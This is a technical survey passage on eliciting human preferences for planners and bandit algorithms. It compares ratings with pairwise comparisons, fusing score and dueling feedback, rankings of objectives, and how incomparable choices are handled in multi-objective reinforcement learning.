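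- With a typical score error of 2, the variance is 16/n. Comparisons win, needing about a quarter as many answers.
- With a typical score error of 0.5, the variance is 1/n. Scores win by about the same factor.

Comparing and scoring work equally well when the typical score error is about 1.02. If the driver can make two comparisons in the time it takes to give one score, that figure falls to about 0.72.

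The researchers also tried both methods on real answers. They repeatedly combined the answers of five randomly chosen people from each group and rescaled the estimates to a range of −1 to 1. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall, comparing | Kendall, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
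| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Scores beat comparisons only on spelling, and by far less than the results varied between repetitions. Even on spelling, comparisons ordered the paragraphs better, which matters more to a planner that only has to pick the best option. The large advantage of comparisons on distances is harder to trust. A coefficient of 0.085 means that the combined scores ordered only about 54% of pairs correctly. That fits the original error rate of 46% much better than the revised 20%, although the two figures don't come from the same set of pairs.

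### Choosing which pairs to compare

In their 2015 analysis, Shah and colleagues tighten the theorem by proving upper and lower bounds of the same order for a family of models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry. They confirm that the choice between scores and comparisons depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. The exact boundary between where scores are better and where comparisons are better is still unknown.

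They also show that the pattern of comparisons affects the error. Suppose all comparisons are equally informative, and sixteen policies form a chain in which the user compares only neighbours. Each of the fifteen links gets a fifteenth of the answers. The estimated difference between the two ends combines the errors of all fifteen links, so its variance is proportional to 15 × 15 = 225. If the user instead compares every policy with one common benchmark, any two policies are at most two links apart, and the variance is proportional to at most 2 × 15 = 30. In general, using a common benchmark is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. The method of Shao and colleagues uses such a benchmark, though for other reasons.

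In another experiment, Shah and colleagues set three tasks, on circles, ages and distances, and divided 140 workers per task among five patterns of pairs to compare. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and comparing them in a chain the largest, as the theory predicts.

### From circles to policies

People can see a circle's size at a glance, and there is a right answer, but neither is true of a policy. The tasks closest to matters of taste were judging taglines and search images, and comparisons had a small advantage or none on those two. Even this measure does not suit a planner with a single user well, because it counts differences in taste as errors.

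Behaviour also takes longer to judge. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designing signals for a robot took an average of 27 seconds per query. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs of robot clips in which most labellers chose the clip with the lower programmed reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Those answers were errors by the standard of the circle task, but they are the ones a planner needs to learn what people like.

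Wang and Shah (2018) write in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that rankings are often easier and faster to give than scores in quick online tasks, where people's scores may also contradict their rankings. They expect these advantages of comparisons to disappear in peer review or laboratory tests, where people put time and effort into each judgement. If so, we could learn little from the seven tasks about careful choices between policies. But Wang and Shah state this to explain the scope of their theory and don't test it.

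The best test so far is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted the model to write three documents, each at a different quality level. The lawyers alternated between scoring the three documents against a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) and comparing them in pairs. Both methods used the same three documents, so comparing didn't give the lawyers more to read overall.

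In 66.9% of comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document intended to be better, while that document received the higher rubric score in 54.2% of pairs. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. So comparing can have an advantage over scoring even when experts work carefully, although the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 pairs and brought lawyers back to judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' edge over chance is associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, the success rate without it would be about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2% (which they didn't adjust in the same way). This doesn't necessarily count against comparisons, since good legal work may have to be longer to cover the difficult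 cases.

The study also provides little evidence about asking for one overall score. On individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same points about three quarters of the time, so these rubrics may have been too coarse to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues stress that the rubrics do have the advantage of showing why one document did better.

### Paintings, captions and translations

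*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods more directly. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings. There were twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they used equal numbers of each.

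Nobody compared a landscape with a flower painting, so the comparisons alone couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting. To put the scores on a common scale, Zhao and colleagues anchored them to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.28 points on average without these anchors and by 0.16 with them.

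Comparing isn't always faster than scoring. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated and compared captions, and comparing saved no significant time. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and a comparison requires about twice as much reading. Agreement was higher for comparisons, though. Weighted trajectory sets would also take more reading to compare than to score, since a comparison involves two sets and a score only one.

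Scoring options side by side is a compromise between comparing them and scoring each one alone. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) reports that people scoring translations spent less time on each one when they saw two at once instead of one. Showing more than two did not make them faster still, but showing three gave the best combination of speed and consistency.

No study appears to have tested ratings against comparisons for robot behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained simulated robots on people's ratings, but apparently had no group that made comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* collected comparisons but no ratings. Its robots earned an average reward of 1,043 when trained on people's comparisons of groups and 648 when trained on comparisons of pairs.

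### One person's 7 is another's 5

Scores are hardest to use when they come from different people. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models yes-or-no ratings from people who agree on the order of the items. Each person has a private threshold and approves of everything above it, so two items of similar quality get different ratings only from someone whose threshold falls between them. A nearly perfect ranking of n items therefore requires on the order of n² people, compared with on the order of n log n comparisons. For 50 items, ignoring constants, that is 2,500 people or about 280 comparisons.

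Wang and Shah prove that a person's scores contain useful information beyond their order, although many researchers conclude that only the order is worth keeping. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer scores only one of the papers, assigned at random, so there are no rankings to use. Picking the paper with the higher score is right only half the time, because the lenient reviewer's score is always higher.

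The size of the gap between the scores still helps, because it is 0.7 when the lenient reviewer has the better paper and 0.4 otherwise. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap. One version is right 53% of the time here. They prove that such a rule beats a coin toss however distorted the reviewers' scales are, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. The gain is small, and a planner whose user can see both options doesn't need it.

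In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other work that favours ratings over comparisons. They suggest using both, since rating is quick but people often give all the best options the maximum score. In their simulations, combining the two worked better than either one alone when the order of the top options mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those options.

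### How much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even accurate, fast comparisons leave out information the planner needs. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another slightly improves the answers to two other prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is far more valuable. They prove that no method can always find the best model using only data on which answer people prefer for each prompt.

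How often people choose one answer over another doesn't necessarily show how much the difference matters to them. Almost everyone prefers the corrected answer, whether the correction removes an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would rate the two corrections as equally important, because it estimates importance from how reliably people notice a difference.

One remedy is to ask people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. A study of this approach collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which the labellers said took roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone, which is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of answer. More persuasively, training on the amounts also improved results on Arena-Hard,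 a separate benchmark of language-model responses.

This is a strong argument for numerical answers, but the numbers still measure the difference between two options. The theorem also concerns comparisons within a single prompt. A user who compared the two models as whole policies, as in the method of Shao and colleagues, could choose the first.

### Setting targets and limits

A user can also give numbers without scoring any option. The traveller who can manage at most three crossings could state that limit. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, call this a hard bound, which no acceptable option may violate. A soft bound is a target. For example, a doctor planning radiation treatment might insist on a bladder dose below 601 centigrays (the hard bound) and aim for less than 513 (the soft bound). In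 each round of the paper's method, the user sees several options and adjusts one bound.

Twenty-one people recruited online used this method and three others to choose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour.

| Type of answer | Average time per answer |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2.8 s |
| Adjusting a bound | 9.7 s |
| Full ranking | 11.5 s |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 s |

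Participants rated adjusting bounds as more mentally demanding than comparing pairs (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5) but better for expressing what they wanted (4.25 against 3.20). After two rounds, adjusting bounds had led to better images than comparing pairs. But two adjustments take about as long as seven comparisons, and the measure of success was based on the assumption that people's preferences consist of targets and limits, which favors adjusting bounds.

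Chen and colleagues also had one expert plan radiation treatment for three past patients, with 30 minutes per attempt. The expert scored 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 with pairwise comparisons, on a scale where the plan the clinic had approved scores 1. For one patient, the plan found with bounds beat the approved plan on both tumour coverage and bladder dose. The difference between the two methods is large, but it comes from a single expert who already thought in terms of dose limits.

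In simulations that counted each adjustment as three comparisons, to reflect the measured times, the basic version of the bounds method again did much better than pairwise comparisons on radiation treatment, reaching 97% of the best possible utility compared with 77%. On a truss design problem, both methods reached 97%.

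## Bandits that receive both numerical and comparative answers

Many systems could collect scores and comparisons side by side. A film site can ask a user to rate one film and also to say which of two others looks better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study how an algorithm should use the two together. (This is a different team from the one behind IMO³.)

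In each round, the algorithm picks one arm to score and two arms to duel. The score is 1 or 0, and each arm has a fixed chance of earning a 1. The duel follows the standard dueling model. Scores and duels are linked only in that an arm with a higher average score wins more than half of its duels against an arm with a lower one. An arm could score far below the best arm and still win 45% of its duels against it. The algorithm therefore can't convert scores into win rates or average the two, and can only combine the conclusions it draws from each.

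Each kind of answer has its own regret. An arm's score gap is the best arm's average score minus its own, and its duel gap is the best arm's chance of beating it minus one half. The total is

R = α × (regret from scores) + (1 − α) × (regret from duels),

where the designer sets α between 0 and 1. If the driver has to drive a route to score it but only looks at a screen to compare two, bad choices of what to score do more harm, and α should be close to 1.

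### Paying only the cheaper price

Each score for an inferior arm gives some evidence against it, and so does each duel with a better arm. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that rarely picks inferior arms in the long run, the total evidence against such an arm from scores and duels must be at least about ln T after T rounds.

Both the evidence and the regret grow in proportion to the number of questions. The cheapest plan is therefore to get all the evidence about an arm from whichever kind of answer costs less per unit, just as someone who needs 2,000 calories at the lowest price would buy only one food. A score costs α times the score gap and gives evidence roughly proportional to the gap squared, so ruling out the arm by scores costs about α divided by the gap. The same reasoning applies to duels. The lowest possible regret is then, up to a constant factor,

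ln T × Σ min{α/(score gap), (1 − α)/(duel gap)},

summed over the inferior arms. This simple form assumes that the best arm is the most informative opponent for each of the others, which is usually true in practice.

For example, suppose route C is the best and α = 0.5. Route A looks fine on a map but is unpleasant to drive. Route B gets nearly the same scores as C, but the driver usually picks C when shown both.

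| Route | Score gap | Duel gap | Cost using scores | Cost using duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 2 |

Two separate algorithms, one for scores and one for duels, would incur all four regret terms, which total 13.25 (times ln T and a constant). An algorithm that rules out A by scores and B by duels incurs only 3.25. While it scores A, it can duel C against itself, which adds no regret.

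If α is 0, scoring a bad option adds no regret, and if α is 1, a bad duel adds none. In both cases the bound is zero, and regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. Ordinary bandit algorithms can't achieve this, because they have no way to explore without adding regret.

### A shared list of candidates

The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, ElimFusion, keeps a single list of candidates for both kinds of answer.

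1. Score the candidate with the fewest scores so far, and hold a duel between the pair with the fewest duels.
2. Remove a candidate if its highest plausible average score is below the lowest plausible average of the current leader, or if the duels show with confidence that another candidate beats it.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left, then use it for everything.

Once scores have ruled out route A, the algorithm stops using A in duels too. Its regret is at most of order

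Σ (α × score gap + (1 − α) × duel gap) × ln T / max{(score gap)², (duel gap)²/K}.

With separate lists, the denominator would contain the smaller of the two terms instead of the larger.

The factor K weakens the contribution of the duels, and it arises because the algorithm spreads them evenly over all pairs. Sixteen arms form 120 pairs, so a poor arm meets the best one in only one of every fifteen of its duels. In the time it takes to duel every pair once, the algorithm collects an average of 7.5 scores per arm. By the counts in the proof, duels remove one of sixteen arms before scores do only if its duel gap is more than about 1.4 times its score gap.

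In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) found the same factor when they analysed elimination with duels alone, and couldn't remove it by the usual methods. They avoid it by returning to Sparring, the pair of competing bandit algorithms for which Ailon and colleagues had no regret bound. They use a bandit algorithm whose guarantees hold even if an adversary sets the rewards, so the guarantees still apply when the opposing algorithm keeps changing its choices. If a Condorcet winner exists, their regret matches the lower bound for duels up to a constant.

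### Tossing a coin between scores and duels

DecoFusion, the second algorithm of Wang and colleagues, aims to reach the lower bound. Ideally it would sort the arms into those to rule out by scores and those to rule out by duels, but the right sorting depends on the gaps, which are unknown, so it tosses a biased coin instead.

In each round, it takes an arm that it hasn't yet ruled out. With probability

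β = α² / (α² + (1 − α)²),

it has this arm duel an opponent, usually the arm it believes is best, and asks for a score of the arm it believes is best. Otherwise it scores the arm it is exploring and has the arm it believes is best duel itself. If that belief is correct, only one of the two answers costs anything. The algorithm stops exploring an arm once either kind of answer has provided enough evidence against it.

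To see why this works, let x be the score gap divided by α and y the duel gap divided by 1 − α. By the lower bound, ruling out the arm must cost at least about 1/max(x, y). With this coin, the cost is about

(x + y) / max(x², y²),

which is never more than 2/max(x, y). The algorithm therefore pays at most about twice the cheaper price without ever finding out which kind of answer was cheaper. In the example with routes A and B, the total comes to about 4.4, compared with the ideal 3.25. At α = 0.8, the coin selects duels 94% of the time.

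The best existing algorithms measure the evidence against an arm by comparing it with all the others. But an arm that scores ruled out early has taken part in few duels, so its estimated win rates are unreliable. DecoFusion therefore excludes arms ruled out by scores when it weighs the evidence from duels, and vice versa.

### Simulated arms

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated arms, running each test 100 times for 200,000 rounds. In the main test, sixteen arms had average scores from 0.86 down to 0.10, and the best arm's chance of winning a duel ranged from 54% against the runner-up to 98% against the worst. With α = 0.5, sharing the candidate list reduced the regret of elimination by 81.3%. DecoFusion had the lowest regret in every setting.

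Both elimination algorithms did worse than a pair of stronger algorithms, one for scores and one for duels, that shared no information. So in this test, choosing questions well helped more than sharing a list. DecoFusion's regret was highest at α = 0.5 and fell towards both ends of the range, as the theory predicts.

The tests leave out the case that best illustrates the theory, in which one arm is like A and another is like B. In each setup, at α = 0.5, one kind of answer had the larger gaps for all the inferior arms. The simulations also can't show whether people's scores and comparisons rank the arms in the same order, as the model requires.

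The two kinds of answer can also come from different periods. *Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses old ratings to speed up learning from new duels, and old comparisons to speed up an ordinary bandit algorithm that learns from rewards.

### Ranking objectives

People also volunteer comparisons between objectives rather than between options. Someone who asks for a "cheap and clean hotel" names two objectives, probably in order of importance. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) treats such a request as a ranking of the user's top objectives. The system then picks a hotel and observes its result on each objective and the user's overall score. That score is a weighted sum of these results, with weights that vary randomly around the user's preference vector.

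They describe the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. The user picks the first objective with a probability proportional to e^w, where w is its weight, then picks the second from those left by the same rule, and so on:

P(i first, j second) = e^(wᵢ) / (sum over all objectives) × e^(wⱼ) / (sum over all except i).

Suppose a traveller has weights of 1 for price, 0.5 for cleanliness and 0 for location. The values of e^w are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The traveller names price first with probability 2.72/5.37, or 51%, and then cleanliness with probability 1.65/2.65, or 62%. The probability that the traveller says "cheap and clean", in that order, is therefore about 32%.

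Adding 1 to every weight multiplies every term in these fractions by e, which cancels. The weights (2, 1.5, 1) therefore give every ranking the same probability as (1, 0.5, 0), so a learner cannot distinguish these two travellers by their rankings, however many it collects.

### Why rankings alone can fail

The missing constant matters because it can change which choice is best. Suppose the objectives are price and cleanliness, and there are two hotels. The first has values (0.9, 0.2), so it is cheap but not very clean. The second has values (0.1, 0.4), so it is expensive and somewhat cleaner.

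| User's weights | Names cleanliness first | Value of first hotel | Value of second hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 62% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1.5) | 62% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The user with weights (0, 0.5) doesn't care about price and should get the second hotel, while the user with weights (1, 1.5) cares about both and should get the first. Adding a constant to both weights raises a hotel's value by that constant times the sum of its entries. The sum is 1.1 for the first hotel and 0.5 for the second, so the first overtakes the second once the constant exceeds 1/6.

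A system that receives only rankings has to treat these users alike. If it shows the first hotel in a share p of rounds, it loses 0.1p per round with the user who doesn't care about price and 0.5(1 − p) with the other user. The best compromise is p = 5/6, which loses 1/12 per round with each user. After 12,000 rounds, the regret is 1,000 for either user and still growing at the same rate.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that learns preferences from rankings alone has regret that grows in proportion to T for some users. The argument works only if the hotels' entries have different sums. If the second hotel were worth (0.4, 0.7), both sums would be 1.1, the constant would raise both values equally, and rankings would be enough to choose between them.

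### What a numerical answer adds

Rankings show that cleanliness has 0.5 more weight than price, so if the weight on price is a, the weight on cleanliness is a + 0.5. The first hotel is then worth 1.1a + 0.1. An exact score of 1.2 from the user would mean that a is 1, and a score of 0.1 would mean that a is 0. One exact score is therefore enough to determine a, whereas without the rankings, the scores would have to determine both weights.

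Real scores are noisy, so MO-PQUCB, the algorithm of Cao and colleagues, fits the weights to both the scores and the rankings. It minimizes a weighted sum of two errors. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and observed scores. The second is the squared distance between the fitted weights and those estimated from rankings, after subtracting each set's average from its weights. Because of this subtraction, adding the same constant to every fitted weight doesn't change the second error, so the scores can determine that constant. A small extra penalty ensures that a solution always exists.

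The algorithm then picks the hotel with the highest optimistic value, which includes one bonus for hotels whose results are still uncertain and another for hotels that would reveal more about the user's weights. All users' visits help to estimate the hotels, but each user has separate weights.

With N users, total regret after T rounds is at most of order

N √(T ln T).

An earlier algorithm by the same researchers, PRUCB, used only scores and had a bound of order N√T × ln T. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √(ln T), or about 3 at 20,000 rounds, if the constants are equal. Longer rankings also reduce the error in the estimated weights. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of objectives named, so naming four objectives per request instead of one halves it.

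With six objectives and weights of at most 1, the proof of the guarantee requires a run of about 2.8 million rounds, but the experiments had at most 20,000.

Misunderstood requests weaken the advantage further. Cao and colleagues let an adversary scramble the objectives in a share ε of the rankings, and show that the weights can't be estimated reliably once ε reaches about one half. Below that, a modified estimator gives each ranking its own correction and penalizes the corrections so that most are zero. With this estimator, the scrambled rankings add a term of order N√(εT) × ln T to the regret bound. If ε stays fixed as T grows, the bound is therefore of the same order as that of PRUCB, which uses no rankings, though it is still smaller than PRUCB's when ε is small.

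### Simulated travellers

One experiment used TripAdvisor reviews, which rate hotels overall and on cleanliness, location, rooms, service, sleep quality and value. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights of ten active reviewers from these ratings, then simulated 20,000 rounds of recommendations from 62 hotels. They did the same for 14 reviewers and 167 beers, and used artificial data with 20 objectives. MO-PQUCB had the lowest regret on all three datasets, ahead of PRUCB and six other methods. On the artificial data, rankings of the top five or ten objectives worked much better than naming only one objective.

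PRUCB received no rankings, so these results show that rankings are useful when they follow the model, but not that real requests follow it. The simulated users ranked their objectives in every round, usually in full, while a real traveller might name only two.

In another test, a language model turned a simulated user's ranking of objectives into a request, and a second call to the same model turned the request back into a ranking. In the paper's example, the original order was cleanliness, sleep quality, service, rooms, value and location. The request mentioned only cleanliness, a quiet environment and great service. The recovered ranking had the first four objectives right and swapped the last two. MO-PQUCB still did much better than the older methods that had no such requests. Regret rose only gradually as the researchers added scrambled rankings and vague requests such as "Please recommend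 a hotel for a business trip".

The formula's predictions also depend on the units of measurement, a problem that simulations can't reveal. The driver with weights (1, 2) for speed and scenery would name speed first 27% of the time. If the planner measured speed in units ten times as large, the same preferences would require weights of (10, 2), and the formula would predict that the driver names speed first almost every time. Cao and colleagues keep the rewards in their theory between 0 and 1, but a traveller who says "cheap" probably doesn't know what a price score of 0 or 1 stands for.

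### Comparing objectives and comparing policies

In the Plackett–Luce model, ranking objectives is equivalent to comparing hypothetical policies that each score one on a single objective and zero on the rest. With two objectives, these policies score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a difference of (1, −1). The entries of this difference sum to zero, so adding the same constant to both objectives' weights doesn't change which policy the user prefers or by how much. With more objectives, the same is true of every pair.

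Real options usually have different totals. The two hotels differ by (0.8, −0.2), which sums to 0.6, so raising both weights by 1 raises the first hotel's lead by 0.6, from −0.1 to 0.5. If the users answer without errors, the one with weights (0, 0.5) picks the second hotel and the one with weights (1, 1.5) picks the first. Comparing the hotels can therefore distinguish these two users, which no ranking of objectives could do.

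The driver's routes are another example of this. A driver with weights (1, 2) and one with weights (0.1, 1.1) would both name scenery first 73% of the time. But the first prefers route C to the coastal route B, by 8 to 7, while the second prefers B to C, by 3.4 to 3.05.

Shao and colleagues' method compares whole policies and mixtures of them. This leaves only the scale of the weights unknown, and the scale doesn't affect which policy is best. If all policies had the same total, the comparisons would also leave unknown a constant added to every weight, but the planner wouldn't need that constant to choose a policy.

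## Users who cannot choose or whose choices form a cycle

Comparing whole policies reveals a user's weights only if the user has them, and a driver who replies "I can't choose" may not. The driver may be indifferent, finding the two routes equally good. Or the driver may find the routes incomparable, because each is better on something that matters and the driver has no rate for trading one off against the other. Other drivers choose easily but in a cycle, preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

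Slightly improving one option helps to distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose a driver can't choose between the motorway route A and the coastal route B. Then roadworks end and A becomes slightly faster. A driver who was indifferent now prefers A, but one who found the routes incomparable still can't choose, even though the new A is better than the old one. A single hidden utility for each route can't explain the second driver's choices, because B's utility would have to equal both the old A's and the new A's, and the new A's is higher.

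A precision threshold complicates the test, because B's utility could lie between the utilities of the two versions of A, too close to both for the driver to notice a difference. Improving A twice, by a noticeable amount each time, rules this out. The first and last versions of A then differ by more than twice the threshold, so B can't be within the threshold of both.

### Four answers instead of two

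Standard utility theory rules out incomparable options by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also assumes transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Together, these assumptions imply that a person's preferences rank all options in a single order.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop the completeness axiom. They note that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, had doubts about the axiom. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962, arguing that being unable to choose is not irrational and that forcing a choice violates the person's rationality. Without completeness, several utility functions can represent one person's preferences,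 and the person clearly prefers one option to another only when all of the functions rank it higher.

Some behavioural evidence supports this. Drago and colleagues cite experiments from 1992 in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study in which people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

They therefore let the user give one of four answers when comparing two trajectories: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. The planner is given the number of objectives, but not how any trajectory performs on them. This reverses the problem of Shao and colleagues, whose planner is given every value vector and has to learn the weights.

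### Why no suitable model has a convex loss

A response model turns the utility differences between two trajectories, one per objective, into probabilities for the four answers. Drago and colleagues set these conditions:

- As one trajectory's lead grows equally on every objective, "better" must become the most likely answer.
- When the trajectories are equal on every objective, "equally good" must be the most likely answer.
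- As each trajectory's lead grows on different objectives, "incomparable" must become the most likely answer.

The planner fits a model by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed answers. For the Bradley–Terry model, this loss is convex in the utility difference, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global minimum. With two or more objectives, no model that meets the conditions has a loss that is convex for every answer.

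The proof considers pairs in which one trajectory leads by x on speed and trails by x on scenery, for every real number x. As x goes to plus or minus infinity, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. The loss is convex in x, and a convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability p for every x. At x = 0, "equally good" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.

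Suppose "equally good" had a positive probability at one end. By convexity, its probability would be highest at that end, but it must be below p there and is above p at the centre. Its probability is therefore zero at both ends, where the two "better" answers share the remaining 1 − p. Each of these must stay below p, so both have positive probability, and by the earlier argument both are constant. The probability of "equally good" is then also constant, so it is zero everywhere. This contradicts the assumption that it is the most likely answer at the centre.

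### A two-objective example

The model that Drago and colleagues propose, multi-objective Bradley–Terry, makes the probability of each answer proportional to e^h. With δᵢ as the utility difference on objective i, s as the sum of the differences and m as their mean, the exponents are

first better: h = s/2
second better: h = −s/2
equally good: h = α
incomparable: h = γ√(Σ(δᵢ − m)²) + β.

α and β set how readily the user gives the last two answers, and γ sets the sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes a 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

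With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the probabilities are as follows.

| Utility differences | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (10, 1) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

For (2, −2), the sum is 0, so each preference has a weight of 1. The square root is √8 ≈ 2.83, so "incomparable" has a weight of e^2.83 ≈ 17.

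The last row is wrong for a rational user, since the first trajectory is better on both objectives. This happens because the formula measures how far apart the differences are but does not account for whether they have opposite signs. With two objectives, keeping γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71) prevents this error. At γ = 0.5, the probability of a clear preference in the last row is about 90%, but the probability of "incomparable" for (2, −2) drops to 53%. With four objectives, γ would have to be both above and below 0.577, so no value of γ works.

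### What the answers reveal about the best trade-offs

The planner can't determine γ even from unlimited answers, because utility differences of (3, 1) with γ = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as (5, −1) with γ = 1/3. It therefore can't tell whether the first trajectory is better on both objectives or worse on one. It can still learn the sum of the differences, which is 4 in both cases, so it can always find the policy that is best when all objectives count equally.

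The number of objectives determines what else the planner can learn about the Pareto front. With two, the answers determine the utilities except for the scale of the conflict and which objective is which. The planner has to guess γ, and Drago and colleagues recommend guessing high. If the guess is twice the true value, trying every weighting covers only true weights from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75). All the policies the planner finds are then good trade-offs, but it can miss those for users who care mostly about one objective.

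With three objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the answers equally well, because the planner can blend the objectives into one another without changing any probability. Policies for nearly equal weights are still on the Pareto front. For other weights, it is guaranteed only that no policy beats the chosen one on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the widest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, there is no useful guarantee.

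Drago and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 simulated answers about paths through a small grid. With two objectives, reaching a target and staying in the top row, the planner recovered both almost exactly, apart from a constant. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the planner wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two.

These results assume that the planner finds the best fit. For two objectives, it can do so by solving a finite number of convex problems. For three, no efficient method is known. If the planner finds only a local minimum, the error bound contains a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

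### Mistaking incomparability for equality

In Shao and colleagues' method, a user who does not choose a side can only reply "indistinguishable", and the binary search then treats the two sides as equally valuable.

A driver might be able to choose only when one option is at least as good on both speed and scenery, and otherwise reply "indistinguishable". Route A is worth (4, 1) for speed and scenery and route B is worth (1, 3), so the driver can't choose between them, and the planner keeps whichever it considered first as its benchmark. If that is B, the search first compares B with a quarter of A, worth (1, 0.25), and the driver prefers B. It then compares B with half of A, worth (2, 0.5), and the driver can't choose. The planner treats this reply as a tie, so it calculates that A is worth twice as much as B. This gives a ratio of scenery weight to speed weight of 0.4, and the planner recommends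 A.

If the planner had started with A instead, the same driver's answers would have made B worth twice as much as A. The weight ratio would have been 7, and the planner would have recommended B. So the planner recommends whichever of the two routes it did not use as the benchmark, and the driver's tastes have no influence on the result.

Milder indecision is less harmful. Suppose a driver is sure only that the weight ratio lies between 1 and 3, and chooses only when every ratio in that range gives the same answer. The search stops when it compares A and B directly, which gives a weight ratio of 1.5. The recommendation is right because Route C is best throughout the driver's range. A separate "incomparable" reply would improve the search further by letting the planner look for both ends of the region where the driver can't choose. Here the ends are value ratios of 0.7 and 1.25, which correspond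 to weight ratios of 3 and 1.

### Telling the respondent which weights to use

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) avoids incomparability by including the weights in the question. The respondent sees two pieces of behaviour and a weight for each objective, and says which behaviour is better under those weights. With weights (0.5, 0.5), route A is worth 2.5 and route B is worth 2, so the respondent should choose A. With weights (0.2, 0.8), A is worth 1.6 and B is worth 2.6, so the respondent should choose B.

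Each list of weights puts all options in a single order. Mu and colleagues assume that answers under the same weights are transitive and don't change over time. The respondent can decline to choose, but the same label covers both equally preferred options and ambiguous judgements.

The planner fits a Bradley–Terry model whose utility is the sum of each objective's unknown reward multiplied by its stated weight, then trains a policy that takes the weights as an input. If an operator later decides that safety matters more, they can change the weights without retraining the policy. In theory, asking questions under all possible weights reveals every policy on a convex Pareto front. For a front of any shape, giving all the weight to one objective at a time is enough, because the answers show which policies are worse than another on every objective.

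Drago and colleagues object that this asks too much of people. A respondent has to judge how much better one option is on each objective, then combine those amounts using weights someone else chose. The weights also supply the information that comparisons alone can't reveal. The criticism is fair for weights such as (0.2, 0.8), but less so when one objective has all the weight, because the respondent then only has to judge which option is better on that objective, such as which is faster.

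The experiments don't settle what happens when users can't choose or their choices form a cycle, because a program answered the questions by computing the true weighted rewards. Each round covered 300 pairs under each of ten lists of weights, for 3,000 answers. The method mostly matched a learner that received the true rewards on three benchmark tasks, and beat it on simulated energy storage and motorway driving. That learner had strictly more information, so its lower results there must come from how it trained.

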